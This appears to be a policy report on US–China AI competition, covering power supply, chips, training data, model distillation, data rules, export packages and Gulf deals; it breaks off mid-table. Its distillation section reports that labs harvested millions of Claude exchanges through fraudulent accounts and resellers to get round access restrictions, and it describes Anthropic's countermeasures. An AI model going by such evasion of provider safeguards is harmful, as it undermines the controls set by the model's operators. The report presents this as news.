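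Existing nuclear plants run day and night and are already connected to the grid. Between 2024 and March 2026, AI-related companies signed firm contracts for 7.1 gigawatts from these plants. They have also announced much larger deals for small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build mostly in factories. The table lists some of the largest nuclear deals, along with the Louisiana gas plants. The dates are those the companies gave when they announced each project.

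| Buyer | Source | Capacity | Expected date | Does it add supply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Susquehanna nuclear plant, Pennsylvania | 1.9 GW | full amount by 2032 | no, already running |
| Meta | Vistra's nuclear plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania | 2.6 GW | late 2026 to 2034 | 0.4 GW from upgrades |
| Meta | Clinton nuclear plant, Illinois | 1.1 GW | 2027 | hardly any, already running |
| Microsoft | Three Mile Island Unit 1, Pennsylvania | 0.8 GW | 2028 | yes, restart |
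| Google | Duane Arnold nuclear plant, Iowa | 0.6 GW | 2029 | yes, restart |
| Meta | Entergy gas plants, Louisiana | 2.3 GW | 2028–29 | yes, new plants |
| Meta | Oklo reactors, Ohio | 1.2 GW | first phase 2030 | yes, new design |
| Meta | up to eight TerraPower reactors | 2.8 GW | first units 2032 | yes, new design |
| Amazon | X-energy reactors | 5 GW | by 2039 | yes, new design |

New reactor designs will not help with this decade's shortage. Technology companies have announced 45 gigawatts of small reactors, but none is running, and the first commercial ones should start around 2030. Most of these agreements have no firm financing, so a company could drop them cheaply if demand for AI were lower than expected. On-site gas plants are closer to operating, but most of their capacity is also still only planned. In February 2026, satellite images of 50 gigawatts of such projects showed that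 work had not begun on three-quarters of the capacity and that only about 5% was complete or nearly complete.

Data centre announcements need the same scrutiny. Fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts, about Britain's peak demand, according to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026). The IEA tracks 93 such sites by satellite and finds that capacity has grown tenfold in two years, though from a small base.

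Companies can also move to where power is available. They favour states such as Texas, and some build abroad, for example in the United Arab Emirates, where a project takes about 22 months compared with 24 in the United States. Within the United States, they rarely build far from cities, so they can face objections from local voters. Kauf found that 19 of 21 large AI data centres under construction there lie within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people.

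### Can China's electricity make up for its weaker chips?

China's plentiful electricity can make up for its chips being inefficient, but not for their being scarce. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix draws about 560 kilowatts, compared with about 145 for Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system. CloudMatrix also has more computing capacity, so the gap per operation is smaller, but it still uses roughly 2.3 times as much electricity.

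One gigawatt would power about 6,900 Blackwell systems, excluding cooling. To match their peak performance, a Chinese company would need about 4,100 CloudMatrix systems, which would draw 2.3 gigawatts. The extra 1.3 gigawatts would use about 11.5 TWh a year. At its 2025 pace, China's annual generation grows by that much every nine days.

The extra power is also affordable. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips, to about 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, the extra electricity would cost about $640 million a year, little more than 1% of the $50–60 billion it costs to build a gigawatt of Nvidia-based capacity.

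The chips are much harder to get. Those 4,100 systems would contain about 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C processors, and the company planned to make about 600,000 in 2026. Matching one gigawatt of Blackwell would therefore take more than two and a half years of production at that rate. Even this estimate is favorable to Huawei, because it compares peak performance. When a training run is spread over three times as many processors, they spend more time exchanging data and failures are more frequent.

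A lack of power isn't holding China back now either. All 600,000 Huawei chips would draw less than 0.9 gigawatts. If Huawei made ten times as many, they would use about 77 TWh a year, or a sixth of what China added to its generation in 2025. Electricity would give China a real advantage only if it learned to make far more advanced chips and memory. It could then start using them quickly, while American companies might still be waiting for electrical transformers.

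Cheap power lets Chinese companies keep older chips running for longer and use processors that would use too much electricity to be worth running elsewhere. Delays in supplying power to American data centers also narrow the US lead in computing power a little, because Blackwell chips sit unused until there is electricity to run them. But an American company short of power can pay for gas turbines or rent capacity in another country, whereas export controls stop a Chinese company from getting TSMC's best production by paying more.

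### Bills and local opposition

Many Americans blame data centres for higher electricity bills, and in some regions they are partly right. PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year, and customers cover the cost through their bills. The price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329 for 2026–27 and $333 for 2027–28, the maximum allowed in each of those last two auctions.

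PJM's independent market monitor named forecast demand from data centres as a key cause. Delays in connecting new power plants and a stricter way of counting gas plants' capacity also contributed. Because the auctions rely on forecasts, households can end up paying for capacity meant for data centres that have not opened and may never open.

Nationally, however, Kauf finds that electricity prices do not necessarily rise where demand grows. Between 2019 and 2024, American states with faster demand growth generally did not have larger price increases. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, so a steady new customer can lower the average price if the grid has spare capacity. The risk of higher bills is greatest where the grid is already full, or where a data centre reserves far more capacity than it uses.

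Opponents also complain about noise, water use and pollution. In Memphis the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, threatened to sue xAI over turbines that it said were running without air permits. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted 20 American projects worth $98 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025.

US federal and state governments are trying to attract data centres and restrain them at the same time. By late 2025 at least 37 states offered tax incentives for them, and the federal government had moved to speed up permits. Yet utilities or regulators in 24 states have approved or proposed special terms under which large users would carry more of the cost and risk. Several hyperscalers have signed a White House pledge not to pass infrastructure costs on to households, but few states legally require data centres to pay the full cost. Georgia's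 legislators considered a ban on shifting these costs to other customers, then settled for looser protections.

States may do better to offer companies a faster start than a tax break. In a model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, losing a typical state tax incentive costs the owner of a 100-megawatt site $338 million, which is less than the owner would gain by getting the site running a year sooner. They suggest that governments offer faster approval in exchange for clean power or investment in the grid.

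Grid operators can also shorten the wait by connecting data centres that agree to use less power when the grid is under strain. If new sites could do this for 0.1% to 1% of the year, or at most about 88 hours, existing power systems could absorb all the data centre capacity projected through 2035. The IEA estimates that flexible connections and better use of existing lines could together let as much as 1,600 gigawatts of the world's queued projects go ahead. A 2025 Texas law lets the state's grid operator cut off large new users in an emergency and requires developers to disclose duplicate applications. Data centre operators tend to resist terms that limit their power use, because their contracts with customers can carry heavy penalties for interruptions.

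Chinese officials worry more about wasteful investment than about household bills. Local governments rushed to build data centres, some of which had few customers, and Xi Jinping has warned against overinvestment. Developers have since cancelled many projects, while some provinces subsidise power for data centres that use Chinese chips.

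## How do companies compete for data, and when do states step in?

Chips and electricity limit how much training a company can do, but what a model learns depends on its data. Companies use six main kinds of data.

| Kind of data | How companies get it | What limits the supply |
|---|---|---|
| Public text and images | Crawlers, which are programs that copy websites | Owners who block crawlers or sue |
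| Licensed archives | Contracts with publishers, forums and picture libraries | Price, and owners who refuse to sell |
| Users' activity | The company's own products | Number of users, privacy law |
| Expert-made training tasks | Specialists write and check them for pay | Experts' time |
| Industrial and government data | Partnerships and public contracts | Secrecy, incompatible formats |
| Rival models' outputs | Paid access, sometimes under false names | The rival's safeguards |

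Anyone can crawl public text, so it gives no company much of an edge. Good text is also running short. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text (a token is a word or part of one), and that the largest training runs would use it all between 2026 and 2032. Website owners have also become less willing to share. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that within a year, owners had told AI crawlers not to collect at least 28% of the text from the best-maintained sites in a popular training set. A crawler can ignore such an instruction, but its operator then risks a lawsuit.

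Data licences cost little compared with chips. Google reportedly pays the forum Reddit about $60 million a year, less than Google now spends on chips, buildings and other capital equipment in three hours.

Spending on expert-made tasks is growing faster. A programmer or lawyer writes a problem along with a way of checking the answer, the model attempts it many times, and training rewards the attempts that pass. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on such practice environments within a year. The firms that supply this work learn what their customers are trying to build. Soon after Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a leading supplier, in June 2025, Google and OpenAI began moving their work elsewhere.

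A company with a popular product collects usage records that nobody else can buy. The developer of a coding assistant, for instance, can see which suggestions programmers kept and which they deleted. Factories, hospitals and government offices hold much data that never appears on the web, but they usually keep it in formats designed for their own use and often treat it as secret.

### Is data the new oil?

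Data and oil are both worth little until somebody refines them, which is what the British mathematician Clive Humby meant when he called data the new oil in 2006. Unlike a barrel of oil, the same data can be used by many buyers, so a publisher can license an archive to five labs and still have it. A given dataset is also useful for fewer purposes than oil is. Ten years of supermarket receipts, for example, would do almost nothing for a model that writes software.

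A ban on exporting data is hard to enforce because data is easy to copy, and no government can be sure of recovering a copy once it is abroad. Officials have some chance of tracing a rack of Nvidia's newest servers, which weighs more than a tonne and comes from a small number of factories, but data can travel over a network or in hand luggage. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on Nvidia chips there.

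China's consumer data helps much more with recommending products or detecting fraud than with building language models. The investor Kai-Fu Lee argued in 2018 that China was becoming the Saudi Arabia of data, because its huge online population pays, shops and travels through a few apps. But a language model needs well-written text and difficult problems with reliable solutions. English makes up over 40% of Common Crawl, the largest public archive of the web, and Chinese about 5%. American platforms also collect data from users all over the world, while most Chinese apps have few users outside China.

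China has a data advantage in particular fields. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) studied Chinese facial-recognition firms that won police contracts. Firms whose contracts gave them access to more surveillance footage later also wrote more commercial software. China may gain a similar lead in robotics, since its factories installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. But if China had a general data advantage, its AI labs would have less reason to go to such trouble to collect the outputs of American models.

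### Learning from a rival's model

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model, then trains a weaker "student" to give similar answers. The teacher can also write new training tasks or grade the student's attempts. Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run.

Distillation saves the student model's developer much of the cost of producing good examples. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. The researchers translated the answers, assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which Alibaba had already trained on trillions of words. Distillation cannot reproduce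 everything a leading model can do, and it does not remove the need for advanced chips.

Distillation is legal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of model outputs to build competing models. Anthropic also refuses to sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Chinese labs get around this by buying access from resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts.

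### The accusations of 2026

As early as 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data from OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. In February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and others of similar extraction in a memo to a House committee. The same month, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and the model's response) to three Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

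In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic's later counts were much higher. The table below gives the figures from its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Because the periods differ, the last column gives a daily average for each.

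| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These totals include some activity that was not distillation in the usual sense. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work, while also saving exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. The figures rest on Anthropic's records and its judgement of who was behind each account. Anthropic also competes with these companies and has long supported export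 controls on chips. American security agencies have since made similar accusations, but they have not shown how much this activity improved the Chinese models.

The US government took up the complaint in April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale" campaigns by mostly Chinese actors. In July he accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, to build Kimi K3. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies believed the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Beijing encourages distillation as a way to spread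 AI through manufacturing, but Reuters found no government instruction to distil American models in the more than 300 Chinese documents it reviewed, according to its report in AsiaOne.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, and said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, DW reported. At least one American lab, Thinking Machines, has trained on a Chinese model's outputs, using Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune (2026). But Moonshot publishes that model for others to use, and nobody has accused Thinking Machines of using false accounts. In September the ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Chinese officials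 had been milder in private talks in Chengdu in July, where they told American counterparts that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

Washington has so far done less than it threatened to. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, over distillation. The White House also defends "legitimate" distillation and open-weight models, which many American businesses use.

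Anthropic's own safeguards may have had more effect. They include shortening the reasoning Claude shows users and checking the identity of suspicious customers. In October Anthropic said early results showed distillers could harvest 90–99% less data, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. These safeguards can also inconvenience honest customers. Some developers had to update their software, and Anthropic said its filters could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

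Sources still disagree about how much Chinese labs owe to distillation. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. The new safeguards partly test this, because progress should slow if the labs depended heavily on American outputs. Z.ai shows some sign of slowing, having missed its November target for GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed the safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But Z.ai still released a smaller model that month, and new American limits on renting chips abroad will make it hard to tell whether the safeguards or the limits caused any later delays.

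### When governments restrict data

Governments have mostly intervened over data that could expose their citizens, soldiers or infrastructure. China's Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law, both from 2021, are among the broadest examples. Under rules that Beijing relaxed in 2024, a company needs a government security assessment before it exports "important data", which regulators define sector by sector. It also needs one to export personal information on more than a million people in a year, or sensitive information on more than 10,000. Giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force also requires official approval.

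Chinese and American rules can combine to limit how a company uses its data. Elon Musk told investors in January 2025 that China would not let Tesla take driving videos out of the country for training, and that the US government would not let it train its system in China. Tesla instead turned to publicly available online videos of Chinese streets.

Even strict rules can fail when a company wants to break them. Anthropic says one of the users whose requests Moonshot secretly forwarded to Claude probably had links to the Chinese military. That user had uploaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside military sites. The user thought Moonshot's own model was analysing the data, but it had gone to an American company.

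The United States long had few limits on selling personal data abroad. In 2023, researchers at Duke University bought records on American military personnel from data brokers for as little as 12 cents each. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 now bars brokers from selling bulk sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or to companies and people with close ties to them. Data counts as "bulk" if it covers the genomes of more than 100 Americans, the precise locations of more than 1,000 devices, or the health or financial records of more than 10,000 people. The rule applies even if names are removed. It allows employment, investment and supplier contracts that would give these parties access to such data, but requires security measures.

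A seller must also make other foreign customers promise not to pass the data on to those countries. Officials cannot easily check whether a buyer in, say, Singapore keeps that promise.

Storing data at home does not necessarily keep it from a foreign government. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid warrant can make a company under US jurisdiction hand over data it controls, wherever the servers are. A Microsoft executive told the French Senate in June 2025 that he could not guarantee French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's consent, though he said it had not happened. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, and Chinese companies have no independent courts where they can contest a demand.

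### What happened to TikTok

Members of Congress feared that Beijing could use TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to obtain data on the app's 170 million American users or influence which videos they saw. In April 2024, Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to US app stores and hosting services. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, relying on the concern about data. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement while the two governments and investors negotiated.

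The TikTok deal closed in January 2026. A new joint venture runs data protection and content moderation for American users. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX own 15% each, ByteDance keeps 19.9%, and other investors hold the rest. Oracle stores the users' data. The venture licenses ByteDance's recommendation algorithm and retrains it on American data, while ByteDance's side of the business still runs advertising and online shopping.

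Both governments could block a deal over TikTok. Washington could threaten Apple, Google and Oracle with fines of up to $5,000 per user if they kept distributing or hosting the app, so it did not have to find and stop data leaving the country. Beijing had put recommendation algorithms under export control in 2020, so ByteDance needed permission to sell its algorithm. Licensing the algorithm to the venture let China avoid a sale and let Trump say that Americans controlled the app, but it left the venture partly dependent on ByteDance.

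### Copyright and competition with China

American labs trained their models on books, articles and pictures without asking the owners, though they object when rivals train on those models' outputs without permission. Their main defence is fair use, an American legal doctrine that allows some copying without a licence, particularly when the copier makes something new. They also cite competition with China. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data and American ones did not, the race for AI would effectively be over.

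American judges have mostly decided the early cases on ordinary copyright grounds. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but could not keep a permanent library of pirated ones. Anthropic later settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, according to Fortune (2026).

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it presented too little evidence of harm. Chhabria warned that training without permission would often be unlawful if the model's output flooded the market for the original works. He also rejected the idea that rulings against AI companies would stop the technology, saying that companies expecting to earn billions could find a way to pay.

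That is a good answer where a lab can negotiate with publishers, but a weaker one for the open web, where no company could find and pay the owner of every page. A general duty to get licences could therefore deprive American labs of a lot of useful text, and Chinese labs would gain if their government let them ignore such a duty. But China's 2023 rules for generative AI require developers to respect intellectual property, and Chinese courts have held some AI platforms liable for infringing images. American copyright owners can also sue Chinese companies that sell to Americans, as Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery did with MiniMax in September 2025.

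Trump accepted much of the companies' argument. In July 2025 he said AI developers could not be expected to pay for every article they used, and that China was not doing so. But his administration's AI Action Plan did not address copyright. In March 2026 the White House told Congress it considered training on copyrighted material lawful but wanted the courts to decide.

Other governments have chosen different rules. Japan has allowed most training on copyrighted works since 2019, and the European Union allows commercial training unless the owner opts out. Britain proposed a similar opt-out in December 2024, but after protests from musicians, writers and publishers, ministers said in March 2026 that it was no longer their preferred option.

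## How do companies and their governments compete for foreign markets?

The United States and China together produce just over 40% of the world's economic output, so most potential customers for AI are elsewhere. Since a company pays to train each model only once, a customer in Brazil who pays more than the cost of inference helps fund the next model. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80% of its consumer usage came from outside the United States.

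Governments want influence as well as export revenue. A foreign ministry that keeps its records on an American cloud cannot switch providers quickly, which gives Washington some leverage over it and leaves less business for Chinese suppliers. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends keeping the most capable compute in the United States and its closest allies, and selling less powerful systems widely enough to crowd out China.

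The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* adds that American standards for using and developing AI will spread with the technology. This is more believable for technical standards than for political ones. An engineer who learned to program Nvidia's chips will probably use the same tools for the next project, but the United Arab Emirates has bought American technology for decades without adopting American rules on free speech.

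Some countries also offer what companies are short of at home. The Gulf states have land, energy and large sums to invest. Abu Dhabi's fund MGX, for example, was one of the first investors in Stargate, OpenAI's programme of data centres in the United States.

### The American package

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" exports, which are packages containing everything a customer needs to run AI. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each package to cover five layers: hardware and cloud services, data preparation, models, security, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. A group of companies offers each package, and an American company must lead the group. Chinese companies cannot join, and no package may include an open-weight model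 that a Chinese company developed.

The department also wants at least 51% of the hardware's value to come from manufacturing in the United States. This target could be hard to meet, because TSMC makes most leading AI chips in Taiwan, and South Korean companies supply most of the memory. The department can still approve packages that fall short.

It can make another exception for what it calls "National Champion Enterprises". These are foreign companies that may, in exceptional cases, supply most of the hardware, or the models, for a package sold in their own country. A package for France could then use models from Mistral, the leading French lab.

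American officials promote the approved packages to foreign buyers and may prioritise the related export licence applications. But approval does not guarantee the companies a licence, a loan or a customer.

The department had received 78 applications by mid-July 2026, three times as many as it expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). In November it announced the first 33 packages and said companies could propose specific foreign deals from 30 November, the Chinese news service 财联社 reported.

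These numbers are evidence that companies want the government's help, but not that foreigners are buying more. *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The programme would make the most difference where a Chinese supplier would otherwise be likely to win, and its rules favour proposals for such markets.

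### The Gulf agreements

The largest American deals so far are with Gulf monarchies. The table shows the main terms. A GB300 is one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2025 | May and November 2025 | November 2026 |
| Local company | G42 | Humain | QAI |
| Planned scale | 5 GW campus | 1.9 GW by 2030 | 300,000 chips through 2028 |
| Chips for the local company | 35,000 GB300s approved in November 2025 | 35,000 GB300s approved in November 2025 | up to 100,000 |
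| American operators | OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft | Amazon, xAI | not named |

The UAE's campus is in Abu Dhabi, and its first gigawatt is under construction, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national-security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. In return for American chips, the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

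Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE G42 and OpenAI Plan 1 GW Cluster in Abu Dhabi* reports that G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle will operate using Nvidia chips. The UAE has the site and the electricity, but the American operators run the computers and answer to the US government. If the UAE seized the site, it would lose the operators' expertise and its supply of replacement chips.

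Washington wanted such safeguards because of the UAE's close ties to China, which had led it to restrict earlier chip sales, according to The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. G42 had already removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. But a month after the May 2025 agreement, American officials had still not decided on the security conditions or how to enforce them, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI* reports.

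The governments have not published the full conditions. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) lists three kinds of requirement and says earlier deals in the region were similar. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI.) Limits on physical access make it harder to remove chips from the building. Limits on remote access restrict who can use them over a network, and "know your customer" checks are meant to stop a Chinese company from renting them through a front company. The department will monitor compliance, which matters because a remote user can do as much with a chip as someone on site.

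The approvals are much smaller than the headline numbers. CNAS reports that the UAE deal would let the country import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts will probably hold 100,000 chips. G42's approval for 35,000 would fill only about a third of that capacity, so American companies need their own licences for the rest.

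Construction has fallen behind too. The first 200 megawatts, 4% of the planned campus, were due in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that G42's data-centre company has now finished the two buildings for this phase and is starting to test them.

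The other 96% is less certain. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). After Iranian strikes in March, the UAE began redesigning the campus as a network of smaller sites, according to a Reuters report cited in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). Reuters could not establish whether the government had approved the new plan.

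Saudi Arabia made its AI agreements with the United States mostly through companies. CNAS counts over $80 billion of AI investment between the two countries, some of it Saudi money going to the United States. Humain, owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, agreed to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000. It also plans a 500-megawatt data centre for xAI. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, promised that the company would not buy Huawei equipment. Humain's first two sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, were each to open in 2026 with about 100 megawatts, so Saudi Arabia has planned far more than it has built.

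Two-thirds of the 300,000 chips in the Qatar deal are for data centres that American companies operate. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, as at Stargate UAE, all 300,000 would need about 600 megawatts. The deal is therefore large for Qatar but small next to what American companies are building at home.

### What China offers

Chinese companies cannot supply enough chips to offer a comparable package, so they compete mainly with cheap or free open-weight models, which customers can run on Nvidia or Chinese chips. Developers give up some revenue but gain users, a reputation, and improvements that outside programmers publish. Alibaba can also rent computing to companies that adopt its Qwen models, because it has cloud data centres in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and elsewhere.

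Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, reported in spring 2026 that Chinese models made up about 41% of its downloads over the previous year. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one company's automated system can download the same model thousands of times.

Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 89% of the chatbot market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It also found that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. DeepSeek's popularity in Russia and Cuba is weak evidence of how it would do against American rivals, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services there. Africa is a better test, and a free chatbot has an obvious appeal where few people can afford a $20 monthly subscription.

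Some Chinese labs keep their best models closed. Alibaba publishes many Qwen models but sells its largest, the Max series, only as an online service. ByteDance does the same with the leading models behind its Doubao chatbot. DeepSeek and Moonshot still publish theirs. Closing a model makes it easier to charge for but much less appealing to foreign governments, which would again depend on an operator abroad.

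Open-weight models also give Beijing less leverage than a cloud service would, because nobody can switch off a copy that a customer has downloaded. They can still spread a point of view. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. But customers can retrain an open-weight model, as the American search company Perplexity did in February 2025 to remove political censorship from DeepSeek's R1.

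Huawei gives China a stronger position in physical infrastructure. It has sold telecoms equipment across Africa, Asia and the Middle East for more than two decades, often with loans from Chinese state banks. In 2009 the China Development Bank offered a $30 billion credit line to Huawei and its foreign customers. A government that already has Huawei's networks and engineers can add a Huawei data centre fairly easily. A cheap loan can also matter more to a poor country than the speed of the chips.

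Huawei has exported few AI chips. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand only a few thousand older processors, and that none of the three countries had yet agreed to buy. Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand from its Chinese customers, so exporting them reduces the supply to Chinese labs.

### How other countries hedge

Few governments want to rely entirely on one supplier. They hedge by buying from both sides or developing some local capacity in case a foreign supplier cuts them off. How far they can hedge depends on what they need and how much of it Washington can withhold.

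European governments depend most on American cloud companies and have become uneasy about it. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 proposals for "gigafactories", large AI data centres with public support. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a year later construction had not begun on any of them, and estimate that Europe's major AI data centres together have less computing power than the one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. Mistral is a European AI lab, and the Dutch company ASML became its largest shareholder in September 2025, but it trains its models on chips from the American company Nvidia.

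India has taken American investment while keeping other options open. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have each promised to spend over $10 billion there, and in February 2026 India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure technology supply chains. But the government also subsidises computing time for local labs, and it said in January 2025 that it would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. Just Security's *Export Controls* attributes India's hedging to Washington's move away from export policy based on predictable rules.

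Malaysia hosts data centres for both American and Chinese companies. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Huawei AI processors, but withdrew the statement within days, after it drew attention in Washington. A November 2026 rule gives American companies another advantage there. It requires new licences for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries but exempts companies with American headquarters that meet reporting requirements, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

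Singapore has hedged more quietly. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built early versions of its Southeast Asian language model on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 it released one built on Alibaba's Qwen.

Even the UAE, which has accepted strict American conditions on chips, has used Chinese models. In September 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on the Chinese model Qwen and run on chips from the American company Cerebras. Washington can demand that a partner give up Huawei because the partner needs American chips, but it has less leverage over a free model that the partner has already downloaded.

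### What sovereign AI gives a country

Sovereign AI means AI infrastructure or models that a state controls, or believes it controls, on its own territory. A state can have much less control than it believes. In 2021 Senegal opened a national data centre, built with a Chinese loan and Huawei's help, and told its ministries to move their data there from foreign servers in the name of digital sovereignty.

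A government can inspect a data centre on its own soil, apply its own laws there and keep the site running if an undersea cable breaks. If it also owns the computers, it can decide who uses them. But if a foreign company operates them, that company's government can still order it to stop or, as the American CLOUD Act allows, demand the data.

In 2025 European officials saw how US government action might disrupt access to American technology. After Washington imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to a Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became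 available again on 1 July. A government that relied on those models would have needed a substitute for more than two weeks.

A country gets the most independence by running an open-weight model on chips it owns, with its own engineers. If the engineers have secured the system properly, foreigners can't switch it off remotely. But foreigners can refuse to sell replacement chips, and AI chips last only three to six years. The country would have time to find another supplier, if one existed. It would also have to accept a model somewhat worse than the best closed ones, which is a bigger problem for cyber defence than for translating tax forms.

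CNAS suggests that technical ways of protecting privacy, such as encryption that hides data from the cloud operator, could ease partners' concerns about sovereignty. These would help protect against spying but would not prevent access from being cut off. Omaar (2025), in *Comments to ITA on the AI Exports Program*, urges Washington to offer an alternative to AI sovereignty based on openness and competition. Foreign customers would be more likely to accept this alternative if they were confident that Washington would not restrict their access later.

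### Does early market share lock a country in?

The argument for exporting quickly is that countries will find it hard to change suppliers once they have chosen one. Whether this is true depends on the layer. The times in the table are rough guides for a large organisation.

| Layer | What a customer has to change | How long it may take |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The connection to the provider, prompts and tests | Days to months |
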